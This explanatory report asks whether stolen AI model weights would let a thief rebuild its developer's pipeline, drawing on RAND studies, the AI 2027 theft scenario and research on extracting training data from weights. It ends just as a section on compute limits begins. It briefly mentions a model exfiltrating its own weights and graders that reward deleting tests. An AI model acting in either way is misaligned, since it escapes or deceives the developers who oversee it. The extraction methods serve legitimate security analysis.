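# Whether a stolen AI model could rebuild its own development, and how far compute would limit it

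## What model weights are, and what it takes to build a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, stored in files that can be copied like any others. Producing the weights takes a large company, a great deal of money and many thousands of specialised chips, whereas copying them takes some disk space. Security researchers have worried about this gap for years, chiefly because a thief could put a stolen model to harmful use. A newer worry is that AI models now do a growing part of the work of building AI models. On this view, whoever steals the weights of a very capable model also gets a system that could do the engineering work needed to build the next one. Doubters reply that the thief would still need the methods, the training data, the chips, and perhaps a government's permission to use those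 chips for a large training run.

Judging between them requires knowing what the file contains and what else a developer needed to make it.

### What is in the file

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of a word long. It turns each token into a list of numbers, combines those numbers with its weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in that text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training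 and saves the weights.

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive. Using two bytes per weight, which is common during training, would double the size. Using half a byte would halve it, with some loss of accuracy.

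Real models are roughly this size. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot's documentation, as reported in HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. Moonshot put the full weights online on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download. A model whose developer releases its weights this way is called an open-weight model.

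To run a model's weights, one needs its architecture, meaning the plan of layers that the numbers fit into, and a program that does the arithmetic. Neither is much of an obstacle. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research institute RAND, notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

### The development pipeline

The weights are the final product of a long process. "Development pipeline" means everything that goes into that process, from the data to the chips.

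Building a model begins with text, code and images. RAND points out that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have little exclusive control over the raw material. They have more exclusive control over the dataset they make from it. Engineers remove duplicates and junk, choose the ratio of code to prose, and use existing models to write more text where the web has too little.

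Before a developer commits months of chip time to one large model, its researchers test ideas on small ones. They change one thing, such as how the layers connect or how fast the weights adjust, then train a model perhaps a thousandth the size of the planned one and check whether the change improves its text predictions. They repeat this at several sizes and extrapolate the results to estimate how well the idea will work at full scale. Many ideas fail, and some that help a small model do nothing for a big one. The techniques that work, together with the know-how around them, are the developer's algorithmic insights. The finished weights reflect the choices that worked but don't record the failed experiments, so someone who has only the weights may have to repeat some of them.

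The next step is pre-training, the long run of next-token prediction described above. It uses thousands of chips at once for weeks or months and is usually the largest single job in the process. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue any text it is given, but it is not yet very good at following instructions or finishing a long piece of work.

Post-training supplies those abilities. Part of it is further training on examples of good answers. Another part, which matters a great deal for models that do engineering, is training on graded practice tasks. Each task has an assignment, a simulated workplace to do it in, and a program that scores the result. A typical task might contain software with a known fault and tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. The model makes many attempts, and the training software uses their scores to adjust the weights so that attempts like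 the successful ones become more likely. Good tasks are slow to write because a careless grader can train the model to do the wrong thing, such as deleting the tests instead of fixing the fault.

Developers evaluate the model throughout this process by testing it on problems that were not used in training. They use the results to choose between versions, decide when to stop training, and look for dangerous abilities before release. A team with poor evaluations can spend a large budget without realizing that its changes do not help.

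Finally, building a model requires software that keeps the cluster (the thousands of linked chips) running. No single chip can hold a large model, so this software splits the model across many chips and passes intermediate results between them at every step. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 20,000 has about eleven failures a day, and in a simple set-up any one of them halts the whole run. The software must quickly detect the fault, swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the weights, because the other 19,999 chips sit idle until it does.

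In practice, developers don't follow these steps strictly in order. They return to the data after a disappointing evaluation, and they use each finished model to help prepare the data and tasks for the next.

### Compute and its three uses

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as one multiplication or one addition. A standard rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

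training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about 4 more. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for those only the weights in use count.)

Training the one-terabyte model above on 10 trillion tokens, with all its weights in use, would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take one chip about 4,800 years, or 20,000 chips just under three months. RAND cites an estimate of the same order, thousands of chip-years, for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

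Training compute, the chip time that goes into the main run, is only one of three uses of compute, and disputes over stolen weights often depend on which use each person has in mind.

Running compute is the chip time spent using a finished model. The rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per weight per token, because the weights are not being adjusted. The chips must also have enough memory to hold the model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so running the one-terabyte model takes at least thirteen of them, far fewer than the 20,000 used to train it in the example. The finished model could process or produce about 30 trillion tokens, or more than 20 trillion words, with the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used in that training run. Anyone with the chips for a large training run could therefore use them for an enormous amount of machine labour instead, but the same chips cannot do both at once.

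Experiment compute is the chip time used to test research ideas. It is easy to overlook because no single experiment is very large, but a laboratory's experiments together can take more chip time than the main training run they prepare for.

Two figures from the summer of 2026 indicate how much compute is involved. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, meaning one as good as the best in the world. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported the leaked remark. A chief executive who wants more chips has some reason to overstate his needs. The same article puts the compute that OpenAI planned for running its automated research "intern" at about eight times DeepSeek's total, measured in effective compute, which also counts gains from more efficient software.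 This second figure shows that running a model, which seems to take little compute for one copy, takes a great deal when many copies are meant to do the work of a research department.

### Why the weights are the target

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and chose to focus on weights over every other part of an AI system. Its main reason is that the weights are the product of all the expensive things that went into them. A rival building an equivalent of GPT-4 has to find the chips, the data and the algorithmic improvements, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this and needs only the model's architecture and the compute to run it, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens. These prices are from 2024,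 but the argument depends on how much more it costs to make a model than to run it.

RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to guard than most other parts of an AI system. The file is large, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or prevent, and few people need full read access to it. An architecture is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many employees have to know it.

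Both reasons concern a thief who wants to use the model as it is. A thief who wants to use it to build a model of his own still lacks everything that, on RAND's list, stealing the weights let him skip. But according to RAND, some of those items are the ones developers find hardest to keep secret.

### Continuation, reproduction and succession

Bootstrapping here means that a copied model rebuilds the pipeline that produced it. The difficulty depends on how much of the pipeline the holder wants to recover.

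The least ambitious aim is continuation, in which the holder trains the stolen model further, for instance to remove its refusals or make it better at a particular job. This skips pre-training. In the example above, further training on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the original run. Long practice on graded tasks can take far more compute, because the model has to generate every attempt before the grader can score it.

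Reproduction means training an equally good model from scratch. It requires every part of the pipeline and about as much training compute as the original took, unless the holder has found more efficient methods. Since the holder already has a model that good, reproduction matters as a test of whether they have the pipeline. A group that can reproduce the model does not depend on stealing the next one.

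Succession means training a stronger model from scratch. The holder needs the whole pipeline, plus new algorithmic insights or more compute than the original developer used. This is the level at which a theft could change who leads in AI for longer than one model stays useful.

Continuation starts from existing weights and succession starts from random numbers, whatever the strength of the resulting model. With enough further training, a stolen model may well end up stronger than it was, and for many purposes its holder will not care that the training didn't start from random numbers. A stolen model could therefore still be harmful even if succession is out of reach. Evidence that continuation takes little compute also doesn't show that succession would.

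### Who might take the weights, and what is known to have happened

Governments worry most about theft by a state. A state may own or control large numbers of chips, can employ thousands of engineers, and needs nobody's permission to train models at home. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). Among other things, they asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals on its staff have privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The question reflects the senators' fear of theft, but it isn't evidence that one has taken place.

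A rival company already has a development pipeline, so it would mainly use stolen weights to see how far behind it is and to catch up. It would also have to consider legal action and its customers' reaction. A criminal group has neither the chips nor much reason to train a successor, and would more likely sell the file, demand a ransom for it, or run the model without its safeguards. The model itself might also copy its own weights out of its developer's control (self-exfiltration). It could then supply its own skilled labour, but at first it would have no chips of its own.

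For all of them, the gain from theft is the difference between the stolen model and the best one they could download for free, so they have little reason to steal when that difference is small. Anyone with enough storage can download Kimi K3 for free, though Transformer judged that it still lagged the leading American models. Developers can also copy some of a closed model's capabilities without stealing its weights, as in distillation, where they train one model on another's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

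Few cases of stolen weights are publicly known, Reuters reported around 1 October 2026 in its coverage of letters that Representative Ro Khanna had sent to AI companies. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited a language model from Meta, in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. In both cases the developer had given the file to selected outsiders and somebody passed it on, which is quite different from a break-in at a laboratory.

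Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two breaches in October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the earlier breach reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced that breach to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) lists model weights among the affected data, as does Inc. Russia, which cites Fireworks itself. Since Fireworks mainly offers open models, the weights were probably customers' adapted versions of publicly available ones. If so, the thieves did steal weights, but gained little they could not have got by other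 means.

It is hard to say how reassuring such a short list is. A criminal group that wants a ransom has to reveal itself, but an intelligence service that had copied a leading model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft or might not want to disclose it.

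## The view that stolen weights bring the engineers with them

Skilled people do much of the work of developing an AI model, and a company that wants to join the leaders has to hire or train them. On this view, someone who steals a model that can do their jobs also gets their skills, because those skills are in the weights.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of this argument in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He worries most that China or another adversary will steal a model able to do an AI researcher's whole job. Even if China were far behind, it could immediately use the model for AI research and start its own intelligence explosion, meaning ever faster improvement in which each model helps build a better one. Any American lead "would vanish". But he concedes that stealing GPT-4 without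 the recipe behind it would do little for China.

### From the file to a better model

The most detailed version of the argument is a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, narrate the next few years month by month, with an invented American company called OpenBrain, a Chinese rival called DeepCent, and a series of OpenBrain models named Agent-1 to Agent-4. The events are fiction, but the numbers are the authors' best guesses, and few other statements of the view have any numbers at all. (The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, and have since moved their forecasts later.)

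The argument is that a model can be copied, so a company that has one gets as many engineers as its chips can run. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027 on about 6% of its compute. AI 2027 estimates that this is equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. By the same arithmetic, a thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's chips, using the same share of them, could run the equivalent of 5,000 such coders.

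The copies then build what the thief did not steal, starting with software. DeepCent's chips are weaker than OpenBrain's and of several kinds, and many cannot use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. This makes its training code more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, which makes it a good job for the newly stolen Agent-2. Within a month or so, DeepCent gets nearly as much out of each chip as the Americans do. This is a modest case of bootstrapping, because DeepCent already had a pipeline and the model only repaired part of it.

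Copies can also produce training data. OpenBrain fills three data centres with copies of Agent-2 that write and filter data day and night, and uses two more data centres to update the weights. Later it has Agent-3 build graded tasks for skills it lacks. A thief could do the same on a smaller scale.

In the story, a model can teach its successor things it doesn't already know through a method called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets the model work on a problem for much longer than usual, or has many copies attempt it and keeps the best answer. This uses a lot of compute but gives better answers than the model's ordinary ones. The developer then trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, learned in this way. The method needs a reliable way to tell good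 answers from bad ones, so it has worked mainly in fields like mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The story assumes that by 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut work.

Finally, the copies run experiments and use the results to tune the training process. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. OpenBrain's better scientists can make up for this, but a thief with few good researchers would have a harder time.

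All this work produces a better model, which does the same work faster and helps to train the next one. Whether the cycle speeds up or gradually stops depends on the returns to research effort.

A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds empirical evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research, but only limited evidence that this has made general capabilities grow faster. A thief who is short of engineers might still benefit from such automation, because catching up requires repeating what others have done, and he can do that without working faster than they did.

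### Which theft is worth most

*AI 2027* uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much a model helps. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company with the model makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes progress from using more chips, which the authors take to be about half of all AI progress. A multiplier of ten therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

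Dave Banerjee uses the same measure in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that he says he wrote hastily. He doubts that a thief could make much money from a stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips to sell access as cheaply as OpenAI does, and other states have little reason to buy the weights if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, if it speeds up research. His example is a future GPT-8 that multiplies OpenAI's research speed by five. A country that stole it could get the same speedup, which would make it much easier to leapfrog the leader.

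The thief gains more because the stolen model is unreleased, so nobody outside the developer can rent its labour. Once a developer sells access to a model, any customer can do so, and a rival may well find a way to become a customer.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader's unreleased model triples the speed of its research, while a rival's own model speeds up the rival's research by half. Measured at the pace of research without AI help, the leader makes three months of progress each month and the rival makes one and a half, so the gap between them grows by 1.5 months every month. If the rival starts six months behind, it is twelve months behind after four months.

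Now suppose that the rival steals the leader's model at the start. Both then make three months of progress a month, so the gap stays at six months instead of growing. It doesn't close because the rival still has to do the six months of research that the leader has already done, unless it also stole the results. At triple speed, that research takes two months instead of six.

This lasts until the leader trains a successor. Suppose the successor takes twelve months' worth of research, which the leader completes in four months, and multiplies research speed by six. The rival, still using the stolen model, now falls behind by three months of progress every month, twice as fast as before the theft. If the rival can train an equally good successor, it finishes two months after the leader, and the gap again stops growing. Without the theft, it would have finished eight months after the leader.

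| Months after the theft | Gap if there is no theft | Gap if the thief trains a successor | Gap if the thief cannot train one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 48 | 12 | 30 |

The gaps are measured in months of progress at today's rate, and nobody trains a second successor during the year. A thief who only uses the stolen model ends the year 18 months closer to the leader than he would have been without it, but he still falls further behind. To keep up, he has to train a successor to the stolen model, and do so again each time the leader trains a new one.

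These figures rest on an unstated assumption that the speed-up does not depend on chips. The example gives the thief the same tripling as the leader, and Banerjee likewise applies OpenAI's factor of five to the thief. But a model speeds up research because its owner runs many copies of it and tests their ideas, and both take chips. If having fewer chips reduced the thief's multiplier from three to two, the gap would still grow by a month every month after the theft. If it reduced the multiplier to 1.5, the thief would be no faster than with his own model. Training the successor also takes chips.

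### The theft of Agent-2

The account of a theft in *AI 2027* is more useful than the bolder versions of the argument because it does not make this assumption. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese leaders believe their spies can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and improve its security, so they must decide whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. Early in the year, Agent-1 would have increased China's research speed by nearly 50%. The leaders wait, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

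At the time of the theft, OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent. In August it still does, with 20% of the world's total against 10%, although DeepCent is by then using nearly all of China's AI compute. DeepCent has given Agent-2 further post-training and put it to work, and a spy has passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit", and its models give it a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. It has lost its last spy and will have to train its own models from now on.

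After the theft, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but the gap has more than doubled when measured in months of progress at the human pace, because OpenBrain now gets far more done in a month. OpenBrain's multiplier was 1.5 in early 2026, so a six-month lead was then worth about nine months of such progress. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, which makes a two-month lead worth at least 20 months. The gap would presumably be larger still if DeepCent had stolen nothing.

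DeepCent's own multiplier is harder to explain. In January, Agent-2 tripled OpenBrain's speed on OpenBrain's chips. By August, a descendant of the same model gives DeepCent a multiplier of ten on half as many chips. The additional speed has to come from further training and stolen methods, so "AI 2027" assumes that continuation works very well. Someone who doubts this would expect DeepCent to be further behind.

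The story also suggests that labour is not the main constraint even for OpenBrain. Its 50,000 superhuman coders speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and because each additional coder contributes less than the last. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. They speed up progress about 50-fold, and the authors say a shortage of compute for experiments prevents a larger gain. The authors believe that models will soon do the work of AI researchers, but they do not think a thief with half the chips would draw level. Aschenbrenner's claim that the lead would vanish is much stronger, and he gives no estimate of the chips a thief would need.

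### One theft or several

A thief who could steal every new model would never need to train one, so it matters how often a theft can succeed. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a companion to the scenario by Romeo Dean, one of its five authors, applies RAND's five security levels separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. The levels rank a developer by the strongest kind of attacker it can withstand. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating the matching kind of attacker over two months. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in late 2024, meaning they could stop opportunistic attempts by professional hackers but not a major criminal group. After the theft of Agent-2 in early 2027, he expects OpenBrain to need about twelve months, with government help, to get from level 3 to level 5, where it could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading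 state.

Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops, and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees are probably more worried than most people, but they also know more about how AI companies protect their weights.

In a note to the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why China does not carry out a second theft, even if security takes a year to improve. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so a similar theft would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident they would notice China preparing a larger operation.

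One author later called the decision to leave a second theft out of the scenario a toss-up, and said that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible. The second theft was left out because OpenBrain and the government could make it much harder fairly quickly, and because China, only two or three months behind, had less to gain from it. A researcher who commented on a draft has since come to think that China probably would have stolen again, or at least obtained what the later models learned in post-training, because developers now seem to be getting more of their results from smaller models with more post-training, and a limit on uploads does less to protect a smaller file. The scenario has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes good, so a second theft would give China two of the three.

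Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights, for the reasons RAND gave about architectures. Dean estimates that a spy could keep up with the most important secrets by smuggling out about a kilobyte a month, whereas the weights take up two terabytes. Dean also estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to the secrets. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence had been following OpenBrain's methods for years before it stole Agent-2, and had sometimes stolen code. Banerjee likewise expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

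A state that steals a model is therefore likely to have more than the weights to work with. That makes the threat more serious, but it also makes DeepCent's progress weaker support for the claim that stolen weights bring the engineers with them. DeepCent also had its own researchers, its own pipeline and a spy inside OpenBrain, and it is unclear from the story how much of its progress came from these and how much from the copies of Agent-2.

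## The view that weights are a product without its recipe

A thief with only the weights would be worse off than DeepCent, because he would have the result of years of work but no record of how it was done.

Training turns text, code and thousands of decisions into one set of numbers. Nobody can reverse that process, and most of the decisions can't be read from the numbers. The model's own skill doesn't obviously fill the gap. If it was trained on public text about AI research, it can draw on what a well-read engineer would know, but not on what its developer discovered and kept secret. A thief who runs a thousand copies gets the equivalent of a thousand capable engineers, all without that secret knowledge.

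Banerjee writes that stealing weights reveals the architecture "but not much else", so a thief would learn little about how to do AI research. This is roughly right, though researchers have learned more from weights than Banerjee suggests.

### What the file reveals

Running a model takes its weights and its tokenizer, a small file of rules for splitting text into tokens, so a thief would want both. From them, he could learn the following.

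| Part of the pipeline | What the thief could learn | What he would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layers, their sizes and usually their names | Some settings in the program that runs the model |
| Pre-training data | Rough shares of each language and of code; stray phrases | Nearly all the text, and how engineers filtered it |
| Learning schedule | A few hints | How fast the weights changed at each stage, and on which data |
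| Post-training examples | Many examples, or close copies | The rest, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Practice tasks and graders | Some of the questions | The simulated workplaces and scoring programs |
| Cluster software | Nothing | All of it |
| Failed experiments | Nothing | All of them |
| Staff know-how | Nothing, unless the developer trained the model on it | Nearly all of it |

The architecture is the easy part to recover. A commenter in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that a weights file lists every block of numbers with its size, and often with a useful name. A thief could find some of the missing settings by trying the standard options and testing the output. Another commenter guesses that the whole job could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the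 design contains. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but a thief would plausibly recognise a standard design quickly and might get stuck on an unusual one.

When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it described their architecture in detail but was vague about the training data. Most of what it disclosed could be worked out from the weights file. *Introducing gpt-oss* lists the larger model's 36 layers, its 117 billion total weights and much else about the design. It describes the training text in one sentence, as mostly English with a focus on technical subjects, coding and general knowledge. A longer technical document, *gpt-oss*, adds that the text ran to trillions of tokens.

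Most of the pre-training text can't be in the weights, because there is no room for it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and found that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If this also holds for large models, the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, with its 10 trillion training tokens, could store

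3.6 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹³ tokens = 0.36 bits per training token.

Even with a good model's predictions, identifying each token of ordinary text typically takes another two or three bits. The weights could therefore hold less than a fifth of the training text, and in practice they hold far less, because they also store everything else the model has learned.

The proportions of the training data are easier to recover than the text. A common type of tokenizer starts with very short pieces of text, finds the pair that occurs most often in a sample, merges it into one token, and repeats. The order of the merges shows which pairs were most common. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to calculate how much of the sample was code and how much was in each language. The sample may differ from the pre-training data, though developers have good reason to keep the two similar. The survey *Data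 Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that recovers the proportions from a model's outputs, and suggests that developers could use them as a starting point for their own mixture. This might save a thief some experiments, but he still wouldn't know which texts the engineers used or threw away.

Other traces are fragmentary. The blog post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examines the numbers that gpt-oss uses to represent each token. For about 936 of some 200,000 tokens, these numbers are unusually small, probably because the tokens never occurred in training. Some of the largest numbers belong to words common in reasoning and code, which might mean OpenAI trained the model on coding tasks last. A commenter objects that too many things affect the size of these numbers for them to support such conclusions. The post's firmest finding, that GPT-5's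 training data included phrases from adult websites, wouldn't help anyone train a model.

### Getting the post-training data back

Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, often under a gigabyte, so a much larger share of it can fit in the weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to recover it. During post-training, a chat model learns to expect a special marker at the start of the user's turn. Given only that marker, the model writes a plausible user message and answers it, and the result is often very close to a real training example.

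They collected about 930,000 of these examples and used them in place of the originals to post-train OLMo 2 7B, a small model whose developer publishes its training data. On most of the eight benchmarks, the resulting model performed about as well as one trained on the original data. It did slightly better on school mathematics (78% against 74%), worse on harder mathematics (17% against 21%), and much worse at following instructions (50% against 66%).

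The method also worked on a model trained by attempting graded mathematics problems. Barbero and colleagues recovered 57,000 problems with answers, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them, and reproduced most of the original improvement. Outsiders can't readily do this with a closed model because its developer controls the markers, but a thief running a stolen copy would control them.

These were small models, however, and the researchers used a stronger one, Gemini 2.5, to clean up the results. Mathematics problems with known answers are also among the easiest graded tasks to recover. A software engineering task depends on a simulated workplace and a scoring program, and the model may never have seen the code for either. The model could probably reproduce the assignment, but the thief would have to build the simulated workplace and the scoring program.

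*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which compares the weights before and after further training, then searches public text for documents that would have pushed the weights in the same direction. A small model trained on 1,000 of these documents sorted news stories with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data. The method did worse on film reviews, with 64% accuracy compared with 55% for random documents and 81% for the real data. A thief would also need the weights from before post-training, which might not be in the stolen file.

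### What leaves no trace

A thief can learn little about the learning schedule from finished weights. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) describes programs that can infer some of an image classifier's training settings from its weights, but those programs were trained on a very large set of trained models. To use this method on a frontier model, the thief would first have to train many comparable models, and a thief who could do that would have little need for the method.

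Weights contain no record of failed experiments, which can cost more than the successful run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out all earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since hardware lasts for years and has other uses, but they suggest that the final run is a small part of the cost.

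### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* in July 2026 as a companion to its earlier report on weights. Its definition of algorithmic insights covers ideas and the code that implements them, as long as they are new and materially improve AI systems. It excludes chips, raw data, finished weights and general knowledge that is already public.

The report sorts insights by when developers use them. Training insights improve a model before or during its main training and include architectures, ways to keep training stable, and methods for cleaning data. Post-training insights add abilities to a trained model, usually at low cost. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable. In a footnote, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that someone can learn some of the innovations behind a model from its weights.

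Methods are harder to guard than weights partly because they exist in several forms. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in the heads of the people who wrote it, so a spy has several ways to get it. Participants in RAND's workshop said that someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of most modern language models, in a casual conversation at a party. At the strictest of the five levels of protection in RAND's report, staff would face travel restrictions, be banned from remote work and have living quarters on site.

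Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they are only one model. A stolen method gives what the report calls a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it in every model they train afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned of this method before publication could have made each of its own models much more useful. But a thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method.

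The report cites a trend that allows a rough calculation of what a theft would be worth, though it doesn't estimate the value of any particular one. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs 2^(24/8) = 8 times as much compute to match an up-to-date rival, so stealing two years' worth of methods would be like having eight times as many chips.

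This is probably too high for a real thief, because much of that progress came from published work that he could read for free. The report's own examples of important insights all come from published papers, which is hard to avoid, but they can't show how much unpublished insights are worth. The 20 experts RAND consulted were mostly security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research, so their judgment is probably more reliable on how secrets leak than on how valuable those secrets are.

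### Could the thief get the recipe as well?

A common reply is that the thief would take the methods too, and Banerjee and some commenters in the forum thread accept this. RAND's findings about how easily methods leak make it plausible, but there is little direct evidence. The Fireworks breach that reached datasets didn't involve a leading developer, and the outsiders who leaked Meta's and Mistral's models probably had no access to the rest of the pipeline. Even if the reply is correct, the main point holds, because the thief would have to steal the methods separately rather than get them from the weights.

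Banerjee also suggests that the weights might contain the methods after all. If a developer trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could ask the model about them. There is good evidence that a model can recite an internal document. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, reports that Richard Weiss, a user, got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a 14,000-token text about its intended character. Weiss regenerated the response ten times and found almost no differences. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained the model on a real document, and said that most of the extracted versions were fairly faithful to it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Anthropic published the full document in January 2026.

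But Anthropic wrote that document to shape Claude's behavior and wanted the model to learn it. The idea that a model could also recite its developer's training code or experimental results is conjecture, and a commenter on Banerjee's post doubts that current models have such material in their training data. Developers may have a reason to train internal models on it, since a model that knows the company's code would be more useful to its engineers. If they do, the unreleased models most worth stealing would also be the most likely to contain the company's methods.

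The best-supported reply is that much of the recipe is already public. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 with details of its training and all the data: 22.4 terabytes of pre-training text, 5.1 terabytes of higher-quality text for a later stage, and more than 1.3 million post-training examples. Using the published code and data, Barbero and colleagues repeated one stage of post-training and came within three percentage points of the original scores on all eight benchmarks. A thief can therefore get a working pipeline for free, but it makes a much weaker model than the one he stole. He would still have to work out what the leading developer does differently, and outsiders can't measure how large that difference is.

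### Continuation, reproduction and succession without the recipe

The missing recipe matters least when a thief wants to train the stolen model further. Outsiders regularly do this with published models without the pre-training data or the original training schedule, and a thief could too. He does need examples or graded tasks for any ability he wants to add. He can extract some of the developer's examples from the model, but to improve it at long engineering jobs he would probably have to build his own graders.

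Reproduction is much harder, because it requires every item in the table. A thief could start from a public pipeline and add the post-training examples he had extracted, but he would have to find the remaining improvements by experiment. Copies of the stolen model might write the code and suggest what to try, but they would repeat some of the developer's failed experiments, and every experiment uses chip time.

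Succession also needs a full pipeline, but not necessarily the original developer's. A rival company could use its own, so lacking the recipe would set it back much less than it would a thief who has to build everything. If the rival's methods were worse than the original developer's, it would need more chips to reach the same result, and few thieves have more chips than the company they stole from.

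## The view that compute sets the limit

On this view, a thief who had the weights, the training code, the data and notes on every failed experiment, but not the machines, would still be a long way from a new model. Running copies of the stolen model, testing research ideas and training a successor all need the same chips, and a chip being used for one of these jobs is unavailable for the other two.

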